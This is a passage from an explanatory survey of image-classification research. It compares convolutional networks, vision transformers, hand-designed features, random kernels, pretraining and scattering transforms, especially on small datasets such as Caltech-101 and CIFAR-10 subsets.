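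The crossover between 9 and 90 million pictures depended on the training method. An improved recipe called DeiT soon made transformers competitive when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures alone. At a resolution of 384×384, a base-size DeiT transformer reaches 83.1% accuracy, according to *CoAtNet* (2021), about five points more than Dosovitskiy and colleagues got with a network of that size and the same photographs. DeiT could also train a transformer to imitate a convolutional network, as *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes, in which case the transformer learned some of the convolutional assumptions from that network.

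Training on altered copies of pictures can have a similar effect, with the designers' knowledge about pictures built into the training recipe instead of the connections. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), a small transformer developed very local attention on CIFAR-100, which has only 50,000 training pictures, when trained with a modern set of alterations and other safeguards against overfitting. Without these, its attention stayed much broader.

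Better recipes helped convolutional networks too. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, which borrows many design choices from transformers but uses only standard convolutional parts, without attention. It matched or beat the transformers of the time. On 224×224 images, the base version of ConvNeXt is 83.8% accurate and the base version of DeiT is 81.8% accurate, according to *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026).

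It was still possible that transformers would do better on much larger collections. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained a purely convolutional network on about 4 billion labelled pictures, then trained it further on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 90.4%, against 90.2 to 90.5% for the best comparable transformers, which had trained on about 3 billion pictures. By their estimate, it also needed slightly less computation than any of those transformers, though they note that it suits the particular chips they used and does less well on others. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that convolution holds a network back when data are plentiful. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had compared transformers with an older convolutional design, which probably explains part of the lead they found.

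### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Convolutional networks and transformers now perform nearly equally well on ImageNet. Wang, Ren and colleagues (*ViT-5*, 2026) compared ConvNeXt with an improved DeiT recipe and with their own updated transformer, all without extra training images.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Operations per picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 89 million | 15.4 billion | 83.8% |
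| DeiT-III-B | Transformer | 87 million | 17.6 billion | 83.8% |
| ViT-5-B | Transformer | 87 million | 17.9 billion | 84.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 198 million | 34.4 billion | 84.3% |
| DeiT-III-L | Transformer | 304 million | 61.6 billion | 84.5% |
| ViT-5-L | Transformer | 304 million | 62.8 billion | 84.9% |

At the large size, the transformers lead slightly but use almost twice the computation. ViT-5 also has several years of later improvements that ConvNeXt lacks, so the table doesn't settle which family is better in principle.

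The choice between convolutional networks and transformers now often depends on practical considerations. Large models that handle both pictures and text mostly use plain transformers, which are easy to combine with language models of the same design. Convolutional networks remain attractive for phones and other small devices. *DINOv3* (2025) trained a transformer with 7 billion parameters, without labels, on about 1.7 billion pictures (a figure from *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026)), and then trained much smaller convolutional networks, called ConvNeXts, to reproduce its features. These smaller networks did slightly worse than ConvNeXts trained with labels on ordinary classification at low resolution, but better at high resolution and much better on tasks that need an answer for every part of a picture.

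Built-in assumptions still help when data are limited, but not always by much. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) added spatial assumptions to transformers and found substantial gains with limited data, but only marginal ones when large models trained on all of ImageNet. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), a convolutional network and a transformer trained from scratch on microscope pictures of single cells scored 88% and 87.8%. Pretraining made a large difference to both.

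Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, measured how the value of an extra assumption falls as data grow. They built a ConvNeXt that treats a pattern the same way after any quarter-turn, just as a convolution treats it the same way after a shift. They trained it and the ordinary ConvNeXt from scratch on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 pictures. The new version was better on all nine, by 10.3 percentage points on average, and its lead on a dataset of $N$ pictures roughly followed

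$$\text{gain}\approx 52.74-9.72\,\log_{10}N$$

This gives 18.5 points for 3,300 pictures, 9.2 for 30,000 and zero for about 267,000. The break-even point is rough because the datasets differ in subject as well as size. It applies to rotation, not to locality or weight sharing.

Adding rotated copies to the training data instead lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 7.7 points on average. The theorem on shifted copies in the previous section does not imply that copies can replace a built-in symmetry here, because it assumes a task in which every shift is equally relevant. Most photographs are upright, so the ordinary network probably had to learn many orientations that did not appear in the test.

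Pretraining on ImageNet removed the benefit of the built-in rotations. Afterwards, the ordinary ConvNeXt was ahead on all nine datasets, by 2.8 points on average.

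## Caltech-101: thirty photographs per class

A slide in Yann LeCun's 2009 talk *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* is headed "Supervised ConvNets don't work with few labeled samples". Its example is Caltech-101, a collection of 9,144 photographs that Caltech researchers released in 2003. The 101 object categories include ants, beavers, cellphones and minarets. Researchers usually train on 30 photographs per category and average the accuracy over the categories. Under these conditions, a convolutional network trained from scratch got 29.0% right, while a system built on SIFT, the edge-direction feature that AlexNet's rivals used, got 64.6%.

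The SIFT system, from 2006, sorts the descriptions of small patches into clusters, called visual words, and counts how often each word occurs in the whole picture and in smaller and smaller parts of it. A support vector machine then compares pictures by how much their counts overlap. As with Fisher vectors, the labels affect only this last step.

LeCun wrote on his slide that the network failed because it had too many parameters to learn from labels alone. He added "(or so we thought)" because he and three co-workers had just found a different cause.

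### Two missing steps

In *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (2009), Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues varied the parts of a small network one at a time. Each of the network's two stages applies 9×9 kernels, passes the results through an S-shaped function and averages them over neighbouring positions. The first stage has 64 kernels. The second has 4,096 and sums their outputs into 256 maps of 4×4 positions. A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, uses the 4,096 values in these maps to choose one of 102 answers (the 101 objects and a background category).

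The design described so far is the convolutional network of the 1990s. Jarrett and colleagues added rectification, local contrast normalisation, or both after the kernels. Rectification replaces each response with its absolute value. Local contrast normalisation subtracts the average response in the neighbourhood and divides by the typical size of the responses there, which makes faint and strong edges more alike.

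They also set the kernels in four ways. The simplest was to fill them with random numbers and never change them, so training affected only the classifier. Another was to pretrain them without labels, by searching for kernels that can reconstruct small image patches from only a few active features at a time. The other two started with random or pretrained kernels and then trained them on the labels in the ordinary way. The lecture slides *Neural networks* reproduce the full results. The main results below all use average pooling and 30 photographs per category.

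| Kernels | Neither step | Normalisation only | Rectification only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, never trained | 8.8% | 19.6% | 33.7% | 62.9% |
| Pretrained without labels | 9.1% | 23.1% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| Random start, trained on labels | 29.7% | 31.0% | 59.5% | 64.7% |
| Pretrained, then trained on labels | 32.0% | 34.0% | 60.5% | 65.5% |

With both steps in place, all the learning combined adds 2.6 percentage points to what random kernels achieve. The two steps add 54 points to the random network and 35 to the one trained on labels. Jarrett and colleagues therefore abandoned the explanation that the network had too many parameters. The networks in the first and last columns have about the same number of parameters and use the same photographs.

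The moving bump from the first section shows why rectification matters so much. The kernel (−1, 0, 1) gave the outputs 4, 4, −4, −4, 0 and 0, positive at the bump's left edge and negative at its right. These average to zero, so average pooling cancels two strong edges. With rectification, the outputs become their absolute values, which average 2.7. Max pooling also prevents the cancellation, and with normalisation but no rectification, the network trained on labels reached 60.0% using it.

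Hand-designed kernels did no better than random ones. Jarrett and colleagues' one-stage network scored 52.3% with Gabor functions, which are patches of stripes that fade towards the edges, and 53.3% with random kernels. A two-stage version that used stored templates as its second-stage kernels scored 55.8%, seven points below the two-stage network with random kernels. Gabor functions alone had lowered the score by only one point, so the templates were probably the weaker part.

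The fairest test of SIFT in these experiments uses the same classifier for SIFT and learned features. Jarrett and colleagues fed features from a single stage of kernels, pretrained without labels, to the pyramid-matching classifier of the 2006 system. The learned features scored 64.0%, practically the same as SIFT's 64.6%. Jarrett and colleagues did not find this surprising, because SIFT also consists of edge filters, a nonlinear step and pooling.

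These results apply to small training sets. Jarrett and colleagues repeated the comparison on NORB, which has photographs of toy-like objects in five categories, taken from many angles, using 20 to 4,860 training pictures per category. With few pictures, random kernels did about as well as trained ones. As the training set grew, the trained network's error kept falling, while the error with random kernels stayed high. Rectification and normalisation also helped less with more data. With 4,860 pictures per category, the trained network had an error of 5.6% with both steps and 6.9% with neither. More data can apparently make up for a poor architecture, which helps explain why LeNet-5 did so well on 60,000 digits without either step.

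### Why random kernels work

Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, proved that a random kernel becomes a useful detector once a network applies it everywhere and pools the results. Their proof covers a layer that squares the kernel's outputs and adds them up, which is similar to taking absolute values and averaging. Let $f$ be the kernel and $x$ a strip of input that wraps around at its ends. The pooled response is

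$$p(x)=\sum_i (f*x)_i^2=\sum_k |\hat f_k|^2\,|\hat x_k|^2$$

where $\hat f_k$ and $\hat x_k$ measure how much of the wave with frequency $k$ the kernel and the input contain. If we fix the overall strength of the input at 1, the values $|\hat x_k|^2$ add up to 1, so the response is a weighted average of the values $|\hat f_k|^2$. It is largest when all the weight falls on the kernel's strongest frequency. The input that excites the unit most is therefore a regular wave, however irregular the kernel looks. Shifting a wave doesn't change $|\hat x_k|$, so the unit responds equally strongly wherever the wave's peaks lie.

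The table shows how the arbitrary kernel (0.5, 1, −0.7) responds to four patterns on a strip of four samples. Each pattern is scaled to a strength of 1.

| Pattern before scaling | Pooled response |
|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 −1 1 −1 | 1.44 |
| 1 0 −1 0 | 2.44 |
| 0 1 0 −1 | 2.44 |

The last two patterns are the same wave, shifted by one step. In a picture, a wave also has a direction, so a random kernel detects stripes of a certain width and slant, much like the kernels AlexNet learned in its first layer. Real layers don't wrap around at the edges, but Saxe and colleagues proved that a wave is still close to the best input, and that the shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the width of the pooled region.

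They then tested how much accuracy depends on convolution by giving every position its own random kernel. Averaged over 11 architectures, accuracy fell by 3.8 points on a reduced version of NORB and by 1.5 points on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Because the kernels were never trained, the drop cannot come from needing more examples to learn them, which is the main reason earlier sections gave for the advantage of weight sharing. Sharing a kernel also makes the pooled feature itself more useful.

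Training improved every architecture that Saxe and colleagues tried. On the grey CIFAR-10 pictures, the best trained network reached 59.5% and the best random one 53.2%. But many trained networks did worse than a random network with better kernel and pooling sizes, so choosing those sizes well could raise the score as much as training. Architectures that scored higher with random kernels also tended to score higher after training. Saxe and colleagues therefore used random kernels to screen designs, which was about 30 times faster than training each one.

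On the ordinary NORB set, Saxe and colleagues' random network scored 95.2%, slightly more than the 94.4% of Jarrett and colleagues' trained network. The random network that had fallen behind when data were plentiful had only eight maps in its first stage, while Saxe and colleagues used 48. With enough random kernels, some are bound to suit the task. A high score for a convolutional network on a small dataset therefore doesn't prove that it learned good features, and Saxe and colleagues suggest reporting the score with random weights alongside it.

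### Features from someone else's photographs

*Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) described the 65.5% network as on par with the SIFT system. That system was four years old by then, and designed features had improved. *Learning Feature Hierarchies for Object Recognition*, a project page from LeCun's laboratory, CBLL, lists over 70% for a pretrained convolutional network and over 75% for a system based on SIFT. The best result was 84.3%, from a 2009 system that combined five hand-designed features.

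Zeiler and Fergus overtook it in 2013 with an eight-layer network they had developed from AlexNet. They trained one version from random weights on Caltech-101 alone. They trained another on ImageNet, then froze its first seven layers and trained only a new final layer on Caltech-101.

| Features | 15 photographs per category | 30 photographs per category |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from Caltech-101 | 22.8% | 46.5% |
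| Designed (best earlier system) | 73.2% | 84.3% |
| Learned from ImageNet | 83.8% | 86.5% |

The text of their paper names a different system, with 81.4%, as the previous best, but the stated lead of 2.2 points fits only the 84.3% result.

Caltech-101 and ImageNet both contain pictures from the web, so the pretrained network might have been trained on some of the test photographs. Zeiler and Fergus found 44 matches among the 9,144 Caltech pictures, at most 10 in any category. They removed these from the ImageNet training set and retrained the network before testing it. Even if the overlap had produced 44 extra correct answers, that would be about half a percent of the collection, far too little to explain a gap of 40 to 60 points between the two versions of the network.

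The version trained from scratch scored 18 points lower than Jarrett and colleagues' much smaller network, which had reached 64.7% from random initial weights with the same number of photographs. The test procedures and image preparation differed somewhat, but the gap is large. The depth and size that had helped so much with a million training photographs evidently reduced accuracy when there were only three thousand.

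Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, did a similar experiment with a copy of AlexNet and reached 86.9%. Their results are easy to compare with those of the random kernels of 2009, because AlexNet's sixth layer also produces 4,096 numbers per picture. In both cases, a linear classifier with 102 answers has 4,096 × 102 + 102 = 417,894 parameters to set from 3,060 photographs. Logistic regression reached 62.9% on the random features and 84.3% on the ImageNet features. AlexNet's larger, colour input accounts for some of the difference, and the rest comes from features learned from 1.2 million other labelled photographs.

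Pretraining therefore doesn't contradict LeCun's slide, at least for large networks. The features are still learned, but from another dataset's labels. On Caltech-101 they are as fixed as SIFT's, so the 30 photographs per category only have to train the classifier. Zeiler and Fergus add that designed features also draw on outside pictures, since Dalal and Triggs chose the settings of their edge histograms through experiments on pedestrians. But those experiments determined only a handful of settings, while pretraining AlexNet on outside pictures sets 60 million weights.

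Zeiler and Fergus trained a separate linear classifier on the features from each layer of the pretrained network, using 30 photographs per category. The deeper layers produced the most useful features.

| Layer | Accuracy on Caltech-101 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% |
| 2 | 66.2% |
| 3 | 72.3% |
| 4 | 76.6% |
| 5 | 86.2% |
| 7 | 85.5% |

On Caltech-101, the first two layers of a network trained on ImageNet give about the same accuracy as Jarrett and colleagues' two-stage network, whether its filters were trained on Caltech-101 or left random. The large gain begins with the third layer. Apparently, useful edge and texture detectors can be designed by hand, generated at random or learned from a few thousand photographs, while detectors for larger patterns require much more data.

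Other small collections gave similar results. On Caltech-256, which has more categories and is harder, the pretrained network needed six training photographs per category to beat the best earlier system trained on sixty. Donahue and colleagues trained a classifier only on pictures of office objects from one camera, then tested it on pictures from another. The same classifier got 91.5% with AlexNet's features and 38.8% with SURF, a designed feature similar to SIFT.

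### Where borrowed features fall short

The advantage was much smaller, or absent, when the new task looked less like ImageNet. On SUN-397, a collection of pictures of places such as abbeys and stadiums, Donahue and colleagues got 40.9%, compared with 38.0% for a combination of many designed features. On PASCAL, whose pictures often contain several objects, Zeiler and Fergus got 79.0%, compared with 82.2% for the best system that used designed features. They suspected that the difference between ImageNet and PASCAL pictures was to blame, but their network was also at a disadvantage because it could give only one answer per picture.

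Human knowledge can also improve results with borrowed features. On a dataset of bird species, AlexNet's features alone scored 58.8%. The score rose to 65.0% when Donahue and colleagues first located the parts of each bird with a separate, partly hand-designed method and then applied the network to each part.

Similar limits still appear with newer and larger models. *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own* (Kim and Baek, 2026) compares methods for telling very similar classes apart, such as types of aircraft. A program first trains on many pictures of some types and is then given a few pictures of each new type. Its score is the average accuracy over all stages. Two methods used unchanged features from CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned web pictures, and scored 48.0% and 49.5% on aircraft. A small convolutional network trained only on the aircraft pictures scored 59.2%. On cars, the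 CLIP methods did better, scoring 76.2% and 79.4%, compared with 68.4% for the small network.

Training on a large body of outside data evidently doesn't guarantee that a model learns the details a particular task needs, and pictures of other aircraft can help more. The comparison somewhat favours the small network, because the average includes the first aircraft types, for which it had plenty of examples. The limit is also partly specific to CLIP, since the frozen features of the strongest recent models did far better on aircraft in Kim and Baek's tests than the small network had. They trained another small convolutional network to imitate one of these models, which raised its score to 76.6%.

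### Few labels with current models

Current pretrained models leave little room for improvement on Caltech-101. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) tested frozen image models on eleven datasets with 1 to 16 training photographs per class. Their best single model, PE-Core-L, is a transformer with 317 million parameters that learned to match pictures with text. They trained only a logistic regression on its features, which took seconds.

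| Photographs per class | Caltech-101 | Aircraft types | Satellite images | Average of 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 70.3% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| 4 | 98.6% | 75.1% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| 16 | 98.7% | 82.3% | 94.8% | 91.4% |

In 2013, Donahue and colleagues reached 33.0% on Caltech-101 with one photograph per category. The two figures come from different test procedures, and the newer classifier also uses the name of each class. Because PE-Core-L places words and pictures in the same feature space, the name "beaver" already indicates roughly where pictures of beavers should lie.

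Bensaid and colleagues work out how much the name should count. Suppose the features of a class scatter around its true centre with variance $\sigma^2$, and the name misses that centre with variance $\tau^2$. The best estimate of the centre from $n$ photographs with average $\bar x$ and a name at $t$ is

$$\hat m=\frac{n\,\bar x+\kappa\,t}{n+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

so the name is worth $\kappa$ photographs. For PE-Core-L, the best value was about 8. With a single photograph, the name then has eight ninths of the weight, and with 16 photographs it has one third. The impressive result from "one photograph" is therefore mostly a result from the name.

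Labelled photographs matter more when a model can't use class names. A version of DINOv3, which was trained without text, averaged 62.0% accuracy over the eleven datasets with one photograph per class, 83.1% with eight and 86.2% with sixteen. *DINOv3* reports that the largest version gets 94.8% on Caltech-101 with a linear classifier trained on all the training pictures.

Overlap between the pretraining pictures and the test pictures is harder to rule out than it was for Zeiler and Fergus. DINOv3's developers collected part of its training data by searching the web for pictures similar to those in existing datasets. According to Bensaid and colleagues, they neither listed these datasets nor documented any removal of duplicates. Web-SSL, a comparable model trained on pictures from a pool that had been cleared of benchmark images, averaged 82.0% with sixteen photographs per class and no names.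 Most of DINOv3's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the search for similar pictures, although some of its four-point lead over Web-SSL might.

Bensaid and colleagues also used the same frozen features to test ten few-shot learning methods that are more elaborate than logistic regression, and none outperformed it. The quality of the pretrained features now matters most. All the models in these tests are transformers, so the results support pretraining in general but provide little evidence about convolution.

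### Designed and learned features side by side

The comparisons on Caltech-101 are between whole systems from different laboratories. But a few studies have tested designed features and convolutional networks on the same small datasets, with and without pretraining.

In *Comparing Local Descriptors and Bags of Visual Words* (2017), Pawara, Okafor and colleagues classified three sets of plant pictures. Their best hand-designed method described small patches by histograms of edge directions, sorted these into 600 visual words and passed the word counts to a trained classifier. They also tested two convolutional networks, a slimmed-down AlexNet and the deeper GoogLeNet.

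| Dataset | Training pictures per class | Best designed method | AlexNet from scratch | GoogLeNet from scratch | GoogLeNet pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folio (32 kinds of leaf) | about 16 | 92.8% | 84.8% | 89.8% | 97.6% |
| LeafSnap (184 tree species) | about 34 | 79.3% | 76.7% | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| AgrilPlant (10 crops and flowers) | 240 | 79.4% | 89.5% | 93.3% | 98.3% |

Pawara and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the networks outperform the hand-crafted features and also learn well on Folio, but on Folio this is true only of the pretrained networks. Trained from scratch, AlexNet scored eight points below the hand-crafted features, which is a clear deficit. GoogLeNet scored three points below, a difference of about 19 of some 640 leaves that could partly be luck. Pawara and colleagues also chose a setting of one hand-crafted method by its accuracy before running the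 final tests, which may have raised its score slightly.

The pattern is consistent with learned features needing more examples than designed ones, but the datasets also differ in content. The Folio leaves lie on a white background, which suits edge histograms. The AgrilPlant pictures show whole plants, fruit or flowers, sometimes with people and cars. Training on random subsets of AgrilPlant would have separated the effect of the number of pictures from that of clutter.

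Antipov, Berrani and colleagues were more careful with their data in *Learned vs. Hand-Crafted Features for Pedestrian Gender Recognition* (2015). They used 19,000 street pictures from ten smaller datasets. Many pictures showed the same person a few seconds apart, so a random split put near-copies of the training pictures into the test set. A published method had scored about 80% on such a split, but it scored 63 to 65% after Antipov and colleagues removed the near-copies.

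They kept 8,365 pictures and compared four kinds of feature, always with the same linear classifier. Two were designed by hand, and the other two came from a pretrained AlexNet and a small network with two convolutional layers trained from scratch. In the first test, they trained and tested on each of five datasets separately, with 792 to 3,432 training pictures. In the second, they trained on all five together and tested on held-out pictures from those five and on five datasets not used in training. The scores are mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

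| Features | Separate datasets | Five datasets together | Five unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained AlexNet | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Small network from scratch | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Histograms of edge directions | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

On separate datasets, the differences were smaller than the variation from one dataset to the next, so the result is a tie. (The other designed features, based on colour and texture, did badly throughout.) On unseen datasets, the edge histograms did little better than guessing, while both networks lost little accuracy. The unseen test set has only 351 pictures, but a gap of 19 points or more is too large to be due to chance. Antipov and colleagues explain that a network, unlike a fixed formula, can adapt its features to the variety of cameras and viewpoints in the training data.

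Among these studies, this is the best evidence for features learned from scratch. But the task had two classes and 7,232 training pictures, more than a hundred times as many per class as Caltech-101 provides. The network was also tiny, with 20 kernels in each convolutional layer. Its designers tried several architectures and kept the most compact one that still performed well, so the choice of architecture again explains part of its success.

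The most recent comparison is also the least reliable. Galkaduwa (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Handcrafted Feature Learning and Convolutional Neural Networks*, classified facial expressions with edge histograms and with a network of three convolutional layers trained from scratch. The network was more accurate on FER-2013, a set of about 35,000 varied faces from the internet, scoring 51.6% against 44.0%. The histograms were more accurate on CK+, a set of about 980 posed and well-aligned faces, scoring 98.4% against 96.9%, a difference of three faces out of roughly 196 test pictures. Galkaduwa describes keeping each person's pictures together on one side of the training-test split for only the third dataset, KDEF. If pictures of the same person were on both sides of the CK+ split, both CK+ scores may be too high, for the same reason as the 80% in the pedestrian study.

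KDEF is more informative. It has about 980 frontal photographs of 70 people. The network trained on only about 110 pictures per expression, yet it scored 72.4% on people it had not trained on, against 58.2% for the histograms. So a small training set doesn't always favour designed features, even when the network isn't pretrained. Still, this was a single split, and the histograms were used only with a linear classifier. A third method, based on histograms of local texture, scored 14.7%, about what guessing among seven expressions would give. Galkaduwa takes this as a sign that texture is not enough to recognise expressions, but the method may have scored at chance level because it was poorly configured.

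## Small image sets without pretraining: fixed wavelets, kernels and tuned networks

Pretraining requires a large collection of pictures that resemble the new ones, and some tasks have none. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, for example, record 13 bands of light, while photographs have three, so a network pretrained on photographs has no inputs for the other ten. Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021), in *Tune It or Don’t Use It*, found that using all 13 bands raised the accuracy of networks trained from scratch on a small set of these images by 9.5%. People with such data have only their own labelled pictures to train on, often between ten and a few hundred per class.

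Researchers usually imitate this situation with random subsets of CIFAR-10. Its full training set has 50,000 photographs, so 50 from each of the ten classes make up 1% of it.

### The scattering transform

The scattering transform is a convolutional network whose kernels a designer chooses in advance. Stéphane Mallat developed the theory in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011). The kernels are wavelets, short waves that fade out on all sides and sum to zero. The designer picks one wavelet and copies it in several sizes and directions. The transform has four steps.

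1. Average the picture over a smooth window about $2^J$ pixels wide. This produces a small, blurred copy without fine detail.
2. To recover the detail, convolve the original picture with each wavelet. Each wavelet is really a pair of kernels, one shifted by a quarter of a wave, with outputs $a$ and $b$.
3. Compute the absolute value $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ at every position, and average the results over the same window.
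4. Before that averaging, also convolve the absolute values with a second, coarser wavelet. Take absolute values again, then average.

With $*$ for convolution, $\phi_J$ for the averaging window and $\psi_\lambda$ for a wavelet of size and direction $\lambda$, the three kinds of output are

$$S^0=x*\phi_J,\qquad S^1=|x*\psi_{\lambda_1}|*\phi_J,\qquad S^2=\big||x*\psi_{\lambda_1}|*\psi_{\lambda_2}\big|*\phi_J$$

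The absolute value prevents the same cancellation that spoiled average pooling on Caltech-101.

The second wavelet recovers part of what the averaging loses. The table shows this for two rows of eight samples that wrap around at the ends, using simple differences instead of wavelets.

| Step | Evenly spaced edges | Clustered edges |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 4 4 0 0 4 4 0 | 1 5 1 5 1 1 1 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |
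| Absolute difference between neighbours | 4 0 4 0 4 0 4 0 | 4 4 4 4 0 0 0 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |
| Absolute difference between neighbouring pairs of those values | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 4 8 4 0 4 8 4 |
| Average | 0 | 4 |

The rows have the same first two averages but differ in the third. More rounds are possible, but they add little. In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, Bruna and Mallat (2012) found that, on the Caltech-101 photographs, the outputs with three wavelets or fewer held about 99% of the signal's energy, and those with two or fewer held nearly all of that.

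A common choice for CIFAR-10 photographs is to use wavelets of two sizes and eight directions. This gives 1 + 16 + 64 = 81 maps for each colour, or 243 in total, each with 8×8 positions. The 16 maps that use one wavelet contain much the same information as SIFT, which has no counterpart to the 64 maps that use two.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

Two people write the same digit with slightly different proportions, so a good feature should change only a little when a picture bends or stretches a little. Suppose a deformation moves the point at $u$ by $\tau(u)$ pixels, and let $L_\tau x$ be the deformed picture. Apart from a small term for abrupt changes in $\tau$, the scattering transform satisfies

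$$\lVert S(L_\tau x)-S(x)\rVert\le C\,m\,\lVert x\rVert\left(\frac{\max|\tau|}{2^J}+\max|\nabla\tau|\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of layers and $C$ a constant. The first term in the brackets covers movement and the second covers stretching. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel involves no stretching, so with a window of four pixels the brackets contain 0.25. Stretching a 32-pixel picture by 5% from its centre moves the edges by 0.8 pixels, which gives 0.8/4 + 0.05 = 0.25 as well. A 32-pixel window would reduce this to 0.075, but the features would then no longer record where in the picture anything was.

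Older invariant features are not stable when a picture stretches slightly. The Fourier spectrum, which records the strengths of the waves that make up a picture, doesn't change when the picture shifts. But if a pattern of 100 fine stripes stretches by 2%, only about 98 fit into the same width, and the energy moves to a different entry in the spectrum. A wavelet for fine stripes responds to a range of stripe widths, so its output hardly changes.

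The theorem applies to every picture without any training, whereas learned kernels have no such guarantee. However, it only limits how much the features of two versions of the same picture can differ, and doesn't ensure that cats and dogs get different features. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017) reports that the transform followed by a linear classifier scored 62.8% on Caltech-101 with 30 photographs per category. The untrained random kernels had scored 62.9% in 2009.

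### Wavelets below, learned layers above

Oyallon and colleagues therefore replaced only a network's first layers with the transform and trained the layers above it. Trained on all of ImageNet, this hybrid reached a top-5 accuracy of 88.6%. An ordinary network with a similar number of parameters reached 88.8%, so fixing the early features barely reduced accuracy.

In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) compared a hybrid with a Wide ResNet on small subsets of CIFAR-10. A ResNet, or residual network, is a deep convolutional network in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, and a Wide ResNet has more maps per layer. The first two rows of the table show the results, averaged over five random subsets.

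The other rows come from *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021), which repeats the comparison and adds a hybrid with adjustable wavelets. Training can change four numbers per wavelet (size, direction, frequency and elongation), or 64 for 16 wavelets.

| Experiment | Features | 100 pictures | 500 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Wide ResNet, all layers learned | 34.7% | 46.5% | 60.0% | 95.7% |
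| 2018 | Fixed wavelets, then learned layers | 38.9% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| 2021 | Wide ResNet, all layers learned | 38.8% | 63.0% | 71.4% | 96.8% |
| 2021 | Fixed wavelets, then learned layers | 43.2% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 92.3% |
| 2021 | Adjustable wavelets, then learned layers | 43.6% | 63.1% | 70.1% | 93.6% |
| 2021 | Fixed wavelets, then a linear classifier | 36.0% | 48.1% | 53.3% | 65.6% |

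In the 2018 experiment, the fully learned network was still behind with 1,000 pictures. In the 2021 experiment, it overtook the fixed-wavelet hybrid somewhere between 100 and 500 pictures and the adjustable one between 500 and 1,000. (At 500, the adjustable hybrid's lead is 0.16 points, well within the margin of error.)

With 500 training images, the Wide ResNet improved by 16.5 points between the two experiments, while the fixed-wavelet hybrid improved by only 7. This changed the training-set size at which the Wide ResNet overtakes the hybrid. The later experiment used a different learning-rate schedule and a wider range of data augmentations. These augmentations followed a recipe developed for CIFAR-10, so they brought in some knowledge from outside the 500 images.

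A small training set can support only limited changes to the wavelets. When training could change every pixel of the wavelets instead of 64 numbers, the hybrid's accuracy with 1,000 pictures fell from 70.1% to 57.6%. With all 50,000 pictures, the difference was less than a percentage point. Starting from wavelets with random sizes and directions also lowered accuracy on the small subsets, but made almost no difference on the full set.

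Fixed wavelets did better on two other kinds of image. One was chest X-rays labelled as positive or negative for COVID-19. With 100 training images, the Wide ResNet and the fixed-wavelet hybrid both scored about 81%. With 1,000, the hybrid scored 91.9% and the Wide ResNet 88.8%, but the test set had only 400 images, so the three-point gap is uncertain.

The other test used close-ups of 11 materials, with 1,188 training pictures. The Wide ResNet scored 51.2%, a linear classifier on fixed wavelets 66.2% and the hybrid 68.8%. Each material had over a hundred training pictures, but they all came from one of its four samples, and the test used the other three. The training pictures therefore varied much less than one would expect from their number. Texture also suits the wavelet transform, which was designed to describe repeated patterns regardless of their exact position.

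### Classifying by similarity

A convolutional neural tangent kernel takes a different approach. It keeps the architecture of a convolutional network but learns no features. As in kernel regression, the kernel is a measure of similarity, and the classifier labels a new picture by a weighted vote of the training pictures:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\Theta(x,x_i)$$

The similarity $\Theta$ is fixed in advance, and training only sets the weights $\alpha_i$ so that the formula gives the right answers on the training pictures. Suppose a cat labelled +1 and a dog labelled −1 each have a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.5 to each other. The weights must be 2 and −2, since 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the cat and 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 for the dog. A new picture with a similarity of 0.8 to the cat and 0.5 to the dog gets 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6, which is positive, so it counts as a cat.

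The similarity comes from a network with weights $w$ and output $f$:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_w \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w}$$

It measures how much the output for $x$ would rise if a training step adjusted the weights to raise the output for $x'$. In an ordinary network, this similarity changes during training. Two dogs that look different may come to count as similar, which is what learning features means. In an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps, each weight moves so little that the similarities stay fixed. The vote above then gives exactly the answer such a network would reach, without any training.

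The assumptions of convolution survive in the similarity. Take the simplest case, a single kernel whose outputs the network adds up over all positions. If $p_i$ and $p'_j$ are the patches of the two pictures, then

$$\Theta_{\text{shared}}=\sum_i\sum_j p_i\cdot p'_j,\qquad \Theta_{\text{unshared}}=\sum_i p_i\cdot p'_i$$

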